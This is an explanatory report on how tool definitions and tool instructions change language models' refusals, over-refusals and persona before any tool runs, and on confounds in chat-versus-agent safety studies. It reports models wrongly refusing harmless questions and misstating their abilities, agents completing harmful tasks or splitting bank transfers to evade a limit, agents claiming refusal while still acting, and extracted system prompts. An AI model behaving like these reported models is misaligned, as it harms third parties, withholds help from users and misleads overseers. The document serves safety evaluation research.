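# How enabling tools changes a language model's behavior before any tool returns a result

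## Tools, tool definitions and the stages of tool use

A large language model is a program that produces text. Many products that use one can also search the web, run code or send email through tools, which are outside functions that other software runs when the model outputs a request. To enable a tool, a developer adds its description to the text the model receives. This description can change what the model refuses, what it answers and how it presents itself, even when the task needs no tool and no tool has run.

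*When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model that fails to answer a question once a tool is enabled, even though it never calls the tool. With no tools enabled, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed. With a tool for looking up the current weather enabled, it replied to the same question that it could only provide weather information. The tool could not have helped with this question, which the model could already answer without it.

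### What the model receives

Anthropic's *Glossary* explains that a language model is first trained to predict the next word of a document from the words before it. Further training turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. The finished model processes text as tokens, which average about three and a half English characters for Claude, Anthropic's family of models. It produces a reply one token at a time, and each token depends on the text in its input so far. That text is the model's only indication that it has a search engine, so a tool that never runs can affect a reply only through the text.

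A language model's input usually begins with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer or the AI company places before the user's first message and that the user normally doesn't see. The programmer Simon Willison gives the example of Claude's web and mobile apps, where the system prompt includes the date and some details about the model because people tend to ask a chatbot about itself. Programs that send requests to the same model through its API don't get that prompt. When Willison asked Claude Opus 4 through the API which model it was, the reply gave the name Claude and the company but not the version.

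A tool definition enters the same input. It consists of a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which lists the information the tool needs in a structured format, usually JSON (a common notation for data). Anthropic's *Define tools* calls the description by far the most important factor in how well a tool performs. It asks developers for at least three or four sentences covering details such as what the tool does, when to use it and what it does not return. One of its recommended descriptions, for a stock-price tool, ends with "It will not provide any other information about the stock or company." That sentence describes the tool, but it sits in the same input as the user's questions, so a model could plausibly treat it as a limit on what the assistant may discuss. The anemometer reply looks roughly like that kind of mistake.

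According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, Claude receives only the developer's schema for a tool and whatever result the developer sends back, not the program behind the tool. Before any result arrives, the model's input is the same whether the tool works or not, so researchers can test the effect of a definition without building the tool it describes.

The effect of a tool definition also depends on the model's training. Anthropic publishes fixed schemas for a few common operations, such as running commands and editing files, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with them. A few words in the input may therefore trigger habits that they don't describe.

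Tool availability means that a tool's definition is in the model's input, even if the model never uses the tool. A tool configuration is the set of enabled tools and their accompanying instructions and settings.

### One request in four stages

Take a user who asks about the weather in San Francisco. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* includes a worked version of this exchange, which divides into four stages:

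1. The definition is visible. The developer's software sends the user's question along with the definition of a tool named get_weather. The definition has one line of description and a schema with one required item, a location.
2. Instructions about tools are present as well. Anthropic's API automatically adds a system prompt that enables tool use, and the developer can add guidance on when to use the tool.
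3. The model emits a tool call. This is a structured output, here the name get_weather and the location "San Francisco, CA". Nobody has looked up any weather yet.
4. A tool result comes back. The developer's code reads the call, runs the lookup and sends the model a second request that contains the result: 15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy. The model then answers the user in an ordinary sentence.

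OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop in five steps: a request with tools, a call, the execution of code, a second request and a final response. This division suits a programmer, who has to write the loop. But it puts the tool definition and the instructions in one step, and anyone trying to find out why a model's behavior changed needs to separate them, because a developer can change either without changing the other.

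The model doesn't run tools itself; other software receives its call and may or may not act on it. Developers call this software a scaffold, and it may also split up a task and send the model many requests in a row. With some tools, such as Anthropic's web search, the AI company runs the loop of calls and results on its own servers, and a single request can trigger several searches before an answer appears. A person using a chat app may see a switch for web search and the finished reply, but little of what the model received in between.

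Many requests include a tool's definition but never lead to a call. If a user asks a general-knowledge question while the weather tool's definition is in the input, for example, the model may reply in plain text. Anthropic says Claude by default answers directly when a question concerns stable knowledge. A definition can also remain in the input after the tool has been used. Both requests in the San Francisco example include the weather tool's full definition, so a tool that a developer enabled for one question can still be defined in the input when the user moves on to something else.

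### Where a change begins

This report covers changes in behavior that happen before the fourth stage, when a tool result arrives. A result gives the model new material, such as a web page, an error message or hostile instructions hidden in a document, and that material is an obvious possible cause of any later shift in behavior. Before a result arrives, the only differences are the text about tools, the settings that go with it and the kinds of output the model can produce.

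A model writes a tool call before the tool returns a result, so a change that first appears in a call can still be caused by the tool's definition or the instructions. Anthropic's documentation gives several examples. If a user asks "What's the weather?" without naming a city, and the schema requires a location, Claude may fill in New York. Anthropic considers this more likely with its Sonnet models than with Opus, which more often asks for the location.

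Instructions also affect whether a model calls a tool. Anthropic advises developers who want more tool use to add a line such as "Use the tools to investigate before responding", and suggests firmer wording if that is not enough. On some Claude models, a developer can force a call. The API then writes the start of the model's reply so that it begins with the call, and the model cannot open with a refusal. Other Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, reject that setting.

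Suppose a model declines a request in plain chat but calls a payment function when it gets the same request with tools enabled. The difference becomes visible when the model makes the call, but everything that led to the call was already in place, so we shouldn't conclude that the act of calling a tool made the model less careful.

A tool definition adds words to the model's input and gives it a new way to respond, and either could change its behavior. Developers can partly separate the two effects with a setting that keeps the definitions in the request but prevents the model from calling the tools.

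### Refusals and safety evaluations

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. It requires them to obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for refusal or a "safe completion", a reply that helps as far as it safely can. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. It depends on a scoring rule for whether to count partial answers, polite changes of subject, and replies that decline in words while a tool call goes ahead as refusals.

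The same refusal can be right or wrong depending on the request. In OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), the ideal reply to a user who wants tips for getting away with shoplifting is "I can't help with that." When a small shop owner asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, that same sentence is the bad reply, and the good reply lists common methods.

The anemometer reply is odder than either. The question is harmless, and the model gave no safety reason, only an inability it did not have. The reply would count as a refusal if the scoring rule includes any withheld answer, but not if it includes only safety objections.

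*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluations as systematic assessments of an AI model or system, before or after release, which may cover performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts. Its glossary defines a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. By that definition, a chatbot with a payment tool and the same chatbot without one are different systems, even if the model inside them is identical. A test of one is evidence about the other only to the extent that the tool makes no difference.

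A safety evaluation tests more narrowly whether the model or system is likely to cause harm. For example, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on requests in areas covered by its usage policy, on user wellbeing, and on bias and integrity. AI companies publish such tests in a system card, a document that reports a model's evaluations and safeguards.

### Three kinds of change

Enabling a tool might change how readily a model does harm, how readily it answers harmless questions, or its tone and persona. Each can change without the others, so a test for one may miss changes in the rest.

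A change in a model's willingness to do harm is the most serious kind. For example, a model might decline to write a threatening message in a plain chat but agree once it has an email tool, or the reverse. Tools also raise the stakes, because they let a model send an email or alter a record rather than only describe doing so, and the person affected may not be the user. A safety tester who measures the refusal rate in a plain chat may overestimate or underestimate the rate in the product people actually use.

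When a model becomes less willing to answer harmless questions, the user loses a correct answer that the model could have given, even if this seems minor by comparison. The user may also wrongly conclude that the model doesn't know the answer, when disabling a tool would have been enough to get it.

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. If a tool made a model decline more requests of every kind, such a test would show an improvement in safety but would not show that the model was also refusing more harmless requests. Testers therefore also give models harmless requests and measure how often they decline them, which is called the over-refusal rate. Anthropic reported both kinds of measure for Claude Opus 5. It is also a mistake to check only whether the model left an irrelevant tool alone, because the anemometer reply would pass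 that check.

Tone and persona include a model's warmth, the length of its replies, and how it describes itself. OpenAI counts tone, personality and response length as part of model behavior. In its *Model Release Notes* for March 2026, it noted that problems with tone, relevance and conversational flow don't always show up in benchmarks but still affect whether ChatGPT "feels helpful or frustrating". Users notice when an assistant becomes curt or starts to talk like a help desk. They also rely on what it tells them about itself, so a person who hears that an assistant handles only weather will probably stop asking it about anything else.

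Testers examine a model's persona partly to see whether it behaves as its maker intended and partly to see whether it is honest. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec, which covers personality and style as well as risky situations. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Model Spec. By that standard, the anemometer reply is wrong both to withhold an answer and to misstate what the model can do.

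The two faults may be connected. Perhaps the weather tool led the model to present itself as a weather service, and it refused for that reason. Or perhaps it would have refused anyway, and the remark about weather was only how it worded the refusal. The reply reads the same either way, so distinguishing these explanations would require experiments that vary the tool definition and the instructions separately, or measurements inside the model.

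## What enabling a tool adds to the model's input

A developer usually enables a tool by filling in the tools field of a structured request, which has separate fields for the model's name, the conversation and the system prompt. Because the model receives only text, other software first converts the tools field to text. That software also adds sentences that the developer didn't write and may never see.

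### How Anthropic's API builds the text

Anthropic publishes an outline of the system prompt that its API constructs for any request with tools. The parts come in this order:

1. An opening sentence, which tells the model that it has access to a set of tools it can use to answer the user's question.
2. Instructions on how to format a call. The outline has only a placeholder for most of these, but it does print a few lines about arguments, including a remark that software will parse the output with regular expressions (a way of matching patterns in text).
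3. The tool definitions, in JSON.
4. The developer's own system prompt, if there is one.
5. Settings that apply to the tools, again as a placeholder.

The conversation comes after all of this. If someone asks Claude what an anemometer is while a weather tool is enabled, the model processes a note about regular expressions before the question.

Anthropic says it designed this prompt to "instruct the model to use the specified tool(s)", yet the opening sentence only describes the tools as available. The outline omits the formatting instructions, which may encourage tool use more strongly or may deal only with punctuation.

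Customers pay for these extra tokens, so Anthropic's *Pricing* lists how many there are. The counts below cover only the constructed prompt, not the tool definitions or the developer's own instructions. They depend on a setting called tool choice. With "auto", the default, the model decides whether to call a tool, and with "none" it can't call any. The settings "any" and "tool" force a call.

| Model | Added tokens on "auto" or "none" | Added tokens when a call is forced |
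|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 286 | not supported |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 286 | not supported |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 286 | 406 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 286 | 406 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 354 | 474 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 290 | 410 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 675 | 804 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 496 | 588 |

Anthropic gives no figures for its Fable and Mythos models.

The numbers vary partly because some models split text into tokens differently. From Opus 4.7 onward, the same text produces about 30% more tokens than before. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 both use the newer method, so the text itself must have shrunk by more than half to bring the count down from 675 tokens to 290.

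The figure for a single model can change too. In October 2025 Anthropic listed 346 tokens for Sonnet 4.5 on "auto", and it now lists 496. Either the company rewrote the text it adds to the input of a model already in use, or it corrected a wrong figure. If it rewrote the text, two researchers who tested Sonnet 4.5 with the same tool, one before the change and one after, would have given it different inputs, probably without knowing it.

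The tool definitions add to this, and their size varies widely. On recent models, Anthropic's tool for running commands adds 325 tokens and its text editor adds 974. Its set of tools for operating a web browser adds about 6,600, including the constructed prompt. If a study reports only that "a tool was enabled", readers can't tell how much was added to the model's input.

### The same question with and without a weather tool

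Anthropic's *Token counting* includes an example that sends the question "What's the weather like in San Francisco?" together with one weather tool. The total is 403 input tokens. The question alone has 41 characters, or about 12 tokens at Anthropic's average of three and a half characters per token, plus a few that mark where the message begins and ends. The two inputs compare as follows:

| Part of the input | No tool | One weather tool |
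|---|---|---|
| Statement that the model has tools | absent | present |
| Instructions for formatting a call | absent | present |
| Tool definition | absent | the name get_weather, a one-line description, and a schema that requires a city and state |
| Developer's system prompt | none | none |
| User's question | "What's the weather like in San Francisco?" | the same |
| Input tokens | roughly 12 to 20 (estimate) | 403 |

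The tool therefore adds roughly 385 tokens, making the input at least twenty times as long. On current models, 286 of those tokens would be the constructed prompt, leaving about 100 for the definition. This split is rough because sample outputs in documentation aren't always updated when the models named beside them change. But it suggests that Anthropic wrote about three quarters of the added text, and that a developer who rewords the tool's description changes only the remaining quarter.

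Enabling a tool adds the same text to the model's input whatever the user writes, even if the user asks nothing. In *Tool choice* (Albert, 2024), a tutorial that now uses Claude Haiku 5.5, the developer enabled a calculator and a tool for recording the sentiment of a text. When a user wrote "Holy cow, I just made the most incredible meal!", Haiku called neither tool and asked what the user had made.

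The log also includes the reasoning that the model wrote before it replied. This reasoning took up 159 of the 204 tokens the model produced, and most of it was about whether to call the sentiment tool, which the model described as odd. The reply alone gives no sign that the tools played any part. This was a single run, and Albert didn't repeat it without the tools, so we can't tell whether they changed the reply.

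Albert's logs also show that forcing a call increased the input from 641 to 772 tokens, with the same message and the same two tools. The 131 extra tokens are close to the 120 in Anthropic's price list, and the other 11 may be the name of the required tool. Forcing a call changes the text of the input as well as the form of the output, and Anthropic doesn't publish the extra wording.

### What the templates of open models add

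Outsiders can read all of the added text if the model is open, meaning that anyone can download and run its files. The developer publishes the model with a chat template, a short program that turns the messages and tool definitions into the exact text the model receives. Templates differ in where they put the definitions and, more importantly here, in whether they include an instruction to call a tool.

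The template for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, is the most neutral of those described here. OpenAI's guide to the format shows a complete input that includes a weather function but no request to use a tool. The system message gives the model's knowledge cutoff, the date and the reasoning effort level, followed by one line that requires tool calls to go to the "commentary" channel (a label that separates calls from the final answer). The tool definitions appear in a second message, after the developer's instructions. The template converts them from JSON into a notation that resembles program code, and the format of a definition may itself affect refusals.

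Alibaba's template for Qwen3 also puts the definitions after the developer's instructions, but introduces them with a sentence telling the model it may call one or more functions to help with the user's query. Anthropic's opening sentence gives similar permission.

By default, Meta's template for Llama 3.1 puts the tool definitions in the user's first message, just before the question. It also adds an instruction to respond with a function call in JSON, using the arguments that best answer the prompt, but includes no instruction for cases where no function fits. Taken literally, this requires a call whatever the user wants. If Llama 3.1 calls a weather tool for a question about history, the template's wording is a likely cause, and the tool's presence alone may not explain the call.

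The person who runs an open model can also change its template. vLLM is a popular program for running open models, and its *Tool Calling* guide offers two templates for Mistral's models. One is close to Mistral's official version. The other adds a system prompt about tool use whenever a request includes tools, which, according to the guide, makes the model much more reliable at making several calls at once. Whether the model receives these extra instructions therefore depends on which template the person chose when starting the server.

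Even a developer's own files may be inconsistent. *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a report posted on the gpt-oss download page, lists differences, mostly involving tool calls, between the published template and OpenAI's description of the format. A researcher who wants to know what a model received should save the final text, because the model's name and a list of tools aren't enough to reconstruct it.

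### Settings that look like "off"

Leaving a tool out of the request is the surest way to remove it from the model's input. Anthropic adds no tokens when a request contains no tools. Several other settings prevent a model from using a tool but may leave the text about it in the input.

Setting tool choice to "none" is the most common of these. On Anthropic's API, the constructed prompt is the same length on "none" as on "auto", so the model still receives text about tools it can't call. The caching rules are further evidence of this. To save time and money, the API can store its work on the beginning of an input and reuse it when the next request begins identically. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching*, the stored input begins with the tool definitions, followed by the system prompt and then the messages, and changing one part discards the stored work on that part and everything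 after it. Changing a tool definition therefore discards all the stored work, but changing the tool choice discards only the work on the messages, which suggests that the definitions and system prompt stay the same.

OpenAI is less clear about this. It says developers can use "none" to "imitate the behavior of passing no functions", which could mean that the definitions are removed from the input or only that the model makes no calls. Its documentation is more explicit about a related setting, allowed tools, which limits the model to some of the tools in a request but leaves the full list unchanged so that caching still works. OpenAI normally inserts every function on that list into the system message, so a model restricted to a weather tool may still have the definition of a payment tool in its input.

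For open models, whether setting the tool choice to "none" removes tool definitions from the input can depend on the version of the server software. vLLM now keeps the definitions by default, whatever the tool choice, and has an option to remove them on "none". In mid-2025, vLLM's *Tool calling* said that "none" removed them unless the server's operator chose to keep them. vLLM's developers also wrote a fix for gpt-oss, because the software had ignored "none" for that model and left the definitions in.

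If the tool definitions are present under both "none" and "auto", an experiment that uses "none" as its no-tool condition compares two nearly identical inputs. A researcher who finds that the model behaves the same in both can conclude that the ability to make a call made little difference, but not that the tool has no effect, because the experiment didn't test the effect of the definitions.

Conversely, a tool can be enabled while its definition is absent from the model's input. Anthropic lets developers defer tools, which keeps their definitions out of the initial input. The model receives a search tool instead, and when it finds a deferred tool, the API adds that tool's definition to the conversation. OpenAI offers something similar for GPT-5.4 and later models. A product could therefore give a model access to hundreds of tools while its input contains only a few definitions, and more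 can be added during the conversation.

On Anthropic's API, turning web search on or off invalidates the cache for both the system prompt and the messages, so the switch probably changes text in or near the system prompt. A developer may also have put instructions about searching in the product's system prompt, and these stay there when the user turns search off unless the developer's code removes them. The model would then have instructions for a tool it doesn't have, and it might try to search anyway or apologize for lacking web access when the user only wanted an answer from memory.

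### What a consumer product adds

In a chat app, the company that makes the product chooses the tools and writes all the instructions. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, and Simon Willison describes it as the only major AI lab to do so. But the published text leaves out the tool descriptions, as Willison points out in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026). When Willison asked Claude to list its tools with exact copies of their descriptions, Claude listed 23, including web search, a weather lookup, sports data, recipes, maps, a search of past conversations and several tools for handling files. Most of these are probably in the model's input even when someone opens the app to ask about a poem.

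Claude itself reported this list of what its input contained, so a tool could be missing or a description slightly wrong. The list also comes from one user account in April 2026, and a user with different features enabled might get another list.

The published prompt for Opus 4.7 does include some instructions about tools. One is to call a tool that could supply missing information before asking the user for it. Another is to check for a deferred tool before claiming to lack access to something, such as the user's calendar or location. The second instruction guards against Claude wrongly denying that it has a tool, but it wouldn't obviously help with the anemometer question, which needed no tool.

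Later in the year, Willison found that the published prompts omitted more than the tool descriptions. The prompt for Claude Fable 5 had mentioned a tool that lets Claude end an abusive conversation. The prompt for Fable 5.1 did not, but when asked, Fable 5.1 described detailed rules for using that tool. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, reports Claude's explanation that separate blocks of text for the session's enabled features follow the core prompt. Claude listed blocks for memory, past chats, web search and citations, and file creation, among others.

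Anthropic hasn't confirmed this account, and a model can be wrong about its own input. But Claude described rules that aren't in the published prompt, and a separate block for each feature would be a sensible way to build such a product. If the account is right, turning on a single feature in the Claude app adds both a tool definition and about a page of instructions, and the user can't add one without the other. The wording of such instructions can itself change behavior, so a before-and-after comparison in the app couldn't show whether the definition or the instructions caused a change.

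Outsiders rely on prompts that people have extracted from the models to learn what these blocks contain. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares two prompts from a public collection of leaked ones. The Fable 5 prompt specified one tool call for a single fact, three to five for a medium task, and five to ten for deeper research. The Fable 5.1 prompt replaces these numbers with a single instruction: "Use as many tool calls as needed to answer well, and no more." Breunig suspects that the newer models had followed the numbers too literally.

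In an earlier comparison, Breunig reported a larger change. The prompt for Claude 3.7 contained instructions to answer most questions from the model's own knowledge and only offer a search when one might help, while the prompt for Claude 4 contained instructions to search immediately when a topic was time-sensitive. The Claude 4 prompt was about 23,000 tokens long, more than a tenth of the model's context window. If these extracts are accurate, a user who noticed Claude 4 searching more readily was seeing the effect of new instructions, perhaps together with new training, and could not tell the two effects apart.

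Even Anthropic, the easiest case, doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code, its programming product, or for Claude Cowork. For other companies' chat apps, outsiders mostly have extracts and model-generated descriptions of the prompts. Anyone who tests a consumer app by switching search on and off is comparing two inputs that nobody outside the company has seen in full. Researchers have more control through the API because they write the tool definitions and system prompt themselves, though a few hundred tokens of Claude's input remain hidden. They need an open model to print both inputs in full and check every word that differs.

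## Why comparing a chatbot with an agent is not enough

An agent is a language model that works on a task by making a series of tool calls, which a scaffold runs. Research on tools and refusals began with agents. AI companies had trained their models to decline harmful requests in conversation, and in 2024 researchers began to check whether the same models declined when they could act.

Language models often refuse harmful tasks in chat but attempt them as agents. *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale, 2024) used 28 harmful tasks, such as offering a senator cryptocurrency for a vote. Llama 3.1 70B refused all 28 in chat. With tools for email, web search and payments, it refused 7 and completed 18. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) used 100 harmful tasks that involve a web browser. OpenAI's GPT-4o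 attempted 12% of them in chat and 74% as a browser agent, though Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 changed much less.

These comparisons changed more than the tools. Kumar and colleagues also reworded the requests. For example, "create a blackmail for someone" in chat became an instruction to write the message and send it to a particular address. They also tested two of the agent's features separately. Giving the models dummy tools made little difference. Putting a web page of about 25,000 tokens before the request also made little difference, except with Gemini 1.5. Something else about the agent, or a combination of features, must explain most of GPT-4o's jump.

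Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, added the parts of a browser agent to GPT-4o in stages. They ran ten harmful requests three times each. The plain model clearly refused every time, and it still did when given only a list of browser actions. Copying the user's goal into the system prompt lowered clear refusals to 93.3%, a drop of only two replies out of 30. With the goal there, asking for actions one step at a time lowered them to 73.3%, and adding a history of actions and web pages lowered them to 53.3%. The scaffold also paraphrased the user's goal, and clear refusals rose by 13.3 points without this paraphrasing. The experiment suggests that a list of actions may matter only in combination with other changes.

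### Agents that search

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, April 2025) reported that models given documents to consult still gave many of the unsafe answers they had given without them, and gave new ones too. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) extended this research to agents that decide for themselves when to search. It tested four small open models and GPT-4o mini, first without search and then as agents with access to Wikipedia or the web. The table gives refusal rates on 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest and 250 harmful tasks for web agents from SafeArena.

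| Model | XSTest: no search | Wikipedia | Web | SafeArena: no search | Wikipedia | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 96% | 68% | 55% | 90% | 62% | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98% | 86% | 88% | 82% | 65% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98% | 79% | 78% | 88% | 63% | 61% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 81% | 79% | 86% | 57% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 85% | 89% | 75% | 68% | 57% |

Another language model graded the replies. Its scoring guide for refusals also rewarded politeness and helpful alternatives, so a difference in tone could have changed some scores.

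On a set of questions about social stereotypes, three of the four open models refused less often when given search than when deliberately modified to stop refusing. The modified Llama refused 74% of the questions, while the ordinary Llama with Wikipedia refused 50%. The exception was Qwen, where the modified version refused 13% and the ordinary version with Wikipedia refused 79%.

The researchers ran several controls to find the cause:

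- **Amount of text.** A single retrieved document produced most of the fall. Up to four rounds of searching, with ten documents each, added little.
- **Quality of the search.** Better queries raised the share of relevant documents found from 16.8% to 49.7%. Safety did not get worse, and some scores improved slightly.
- **Safety instructions.** Asking the agent to consider ethical and legal concerns usually restored part of the lost refusals. But GPT-4o mini with Wikipedia refused fewer XSTest prompts with these instructions (76%) than without them (85%).
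- **Model size.** On SafeArena, Wikipedia access cut refusals from 82% to 24% in the smallest Gemma 3 model and from 91% to 70% in the largest.
- **Other tools.** In a further test on XSTest, refusals fell from 97% without tools to 88% with web search and 85% with a wider set that included code execution and email. OpenAI's commercial agent, Operator, refused 79%.
- **Harmless prompts.** Web access made no significant difference to how harmful the replies were. This check did not cover whether the model also declined harmless questions more often.

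The controls make it unlikely that a flood of bad search results explains the fall. But even the smallest search condition included a document and the agent's instructions. None of the controls gave a model a search tool that returned nothing, or put the same document into an ordinary chat. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the presence of retrieved text, and suggest that instructions to "retrieve and answer" may override safety training. Their results fit both explanations, as well as an effect of the search tool's definition.

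### A bank transfer with a $1,000 limit

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) removed several of these differences by giving Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B the same prompts, policies and system instructions with and without tools. The experiment used a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. With tools enabled, the models could make transfers and write to a log file.

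There were 50 prompts of each of five types. Some were plain requests, while others described the transfer as an internal adjustment, required arithmetic, invoked an administrator's authority or described an emergency. Two models each ran every prompt without tools, with tools in a bank that blocked forbidden transfers, and with tools in a bank that recorded forbidden transfers but let them through, for a total of 1,500 runs.

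| Type of request | Llama: unsafe advice, no tools | Llama: violating calls, with tools | Mistral: unsafe advice, no tools | Mistral: violating calls, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 63% | none reported | 0% |
| Internal adjustment | 0% | 85% | none reported | 76% |
| Arithmetic | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

The abstract credits both models with perfect compliance in text, but Mistral's results contradict this. In emergencies, its two rates are the same.

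More importantly, the two columns for each model measure different things. A model without tools can't make a transfer, so its rate of forbidden transfers had to be zero. The researchers acknowledge this and use the text condition only to check what the model writes. In their example, the user asks for a $2,000 transfer and the model without tools replies that it can't exceed the limit, though it couldn't have transferred any amount. For a closer comparison, the researchers could ask this model to write out the transfer order it would submit, then apply the same rule to that order as to a real call.

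The results with tools are still alarming. Llama received a clear limit and broke it in 63% of runs with plain requests. A bank would want to know that, however the model behaves in chat. But the experiment doesn't establish how much of the behavior came from reading the tool definitions and how much from being able to act on them. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, and their stepwise design includes a condition in which the model can see the tools but is told to answer in words.

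The experiment also counted attempted violations separately from completed ones. On arithmetic requests, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases and completed one in 41%, so counting only completed transfers would have missed half of the attempts.

In the published example, the model split the $2,000 into two transfers in the permissive bank but first tried to send the whole amount in the strict bank. This is puzzling because the model supposedly had the same input in both and ran at the setting that minimizes randomness, so its first call should have been the same. Either the inputs differed or the runs were less repeatable than the researchers intended.

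### Six confounds and their controls

A confound is another difference between two conditions that could produce the result by itself. Comparisons of chatbots with agents commonly have six:

| Confound | How the agent's condition differs | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Longer input | Tool text and instructions add hundreds or thousands of tokens | Add neutral text of equal length to the no-tool input |
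| Agent role | The system prompt describes an agent that completes tasks | Use the same role in both conditions |
| Rewritten request | "Write a threat" becomes "email this threat to Sam" | Keep the request identical, word for word |
| Instructions to act | The model is under orders to use tools or finish the job | Give both conditions the same instructions, or test every combination |
| Different scoring | A judge reads text in chat, while a program checks tool calls | Apply one rule to the whole output, text and calls, in both conditions |
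| Retrieved content | The model reads web pages or other tool results | Score the output before any result arrives |

Length alone looks like a weak explanation. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) asked five open models 346 harmful questions with no documents, documents containing the answer, documents on the same topic, or random harmless documents. Every model gave unsafe replies most often when the documents contained the answer and least often when they were random.

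But that second result may not reflect better judgment. Gemma 3 12B gave the correct harmful answer to 25.7% of the questions with no documents and to 2.0% with random documents. Perhaps it searched the documents for the answer, didn't find it and stopped, much as the model with the weather tool failed to identify an anemometer. Testers can also vary the kind of added text. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) describes tests of agents in which the padding was random tokens, fiction, related Wikipedia articles or descriptions of other tasks.

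Rewriting the request when adding tools is harder to avoid. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tests five open models using a design adapted from an earlier benchmark called GAP. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe call when it had tools. But the chat prompts didn't mention tools, while the agent prompts named specific ones, and the researchers say they can't attribute the failures to the tools alone. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* reports lower refusal rates across 1,040 matched pairs of prompts, but one prompt in each pair restates the request as a tool operation.

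Some requests, such as "email this to Sam", make little sense when the model has no email tool. Identical wording therefore works best for requests that make sense with or without tools, such as a question the model could answer from memory or look up.

Researchers can test the effect of the instruction format separately from the effect of the tools. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial models that accept images, using two prompt structures, each with tools on and off. Turning tools on raised the rate at which models failed to refuse by about 4 points under either structure, while switching structures changed it by at most half a point.

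A separate test measured the effect of a tool's result. The failure rate was 34.0% with a working zoom tool and 34.2% with a fake one that returned the original image. So the new visual detail wasn't the main cause of the failures, although the fake tool still added a result to the input.

They also found that when a model had refused a request without tools, it almost always refused it again with tools available if it didn't call one. This doesn't show that an unused tool is harmless, because the model chooses whether to call a tool, and a model that is about to refuse has little reason to zoom in on a picture. The runs without calls therefore contain disproportionately many requests that the model would have refused anyway. To find the effect of a call, researchers have to control whether it happens.

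Differences in scoring can create a gap between a chatbot and an agent even when they behave the same way. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), a widely used set of harmful agent tasks, counts a reply as a refusal only if it contains nothing else. This excludes replies that raise a legal concern and then help, and replies that blame a technical problem, though a looser rule might count both. Kumar and colleagues found agents that wrote "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request" and then kept clicking. A judge that read only the text could record a refusal, while a program that checked actions would record a violation.

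A low rate of unsafe calls can also mislead. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, Command R 7B called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe. It looked relatively safe mostly because it seldom used tools. Even Rodríguez and colleagues, who control for most of the other confounds, score the two conditions differently, using a judge model for chat replies and a program that looks for calls when tools are present.

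### A paired test, worked through

Suppose a researcher has removed all six confounds and runs 200 harmful prompts twice, once with a tool's definition in the input and once without it. The results might look like this:

| | Refused with the tool | Not refused with the tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refused without the tool** | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| **Not refused without the tool** | 10 | 70 | 80 |
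| **Total** | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The refusal rate falls from 60% to 50%. Of the 200 prompts, 160 have the same outcome in both conditions, so the change comes entirely from the other 40. Of these, 30 are no longer refused and 10 are newly refused, which gives a net drop of (30 − 10) / 200 = 10 percentage points.

A different set of 200 prompts would have given a somewhat different figure. The standard error, which measures this uncertainty, is √(30 + 10 − (30 − 10)²/200) / 200, or about 3.1 points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of 6 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 16 points. Treating the results as two unrelated groups of 200 would widen the interval to about 0.3 to 20 points. Pairing narrows the interval because some prompts are much easier to refuse than others, and comparing each prompt with itself removes that variation.

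McNemar's test is a way to check whether chance could explain why 30 prompts changed in one direction and 10 in the other. If the tool made no difference, a prompt whose outcome changed would be equally likely to change in either direction, so the expected split would be 20 and 20. The test statistic is (30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven only about 0.2% of the time.

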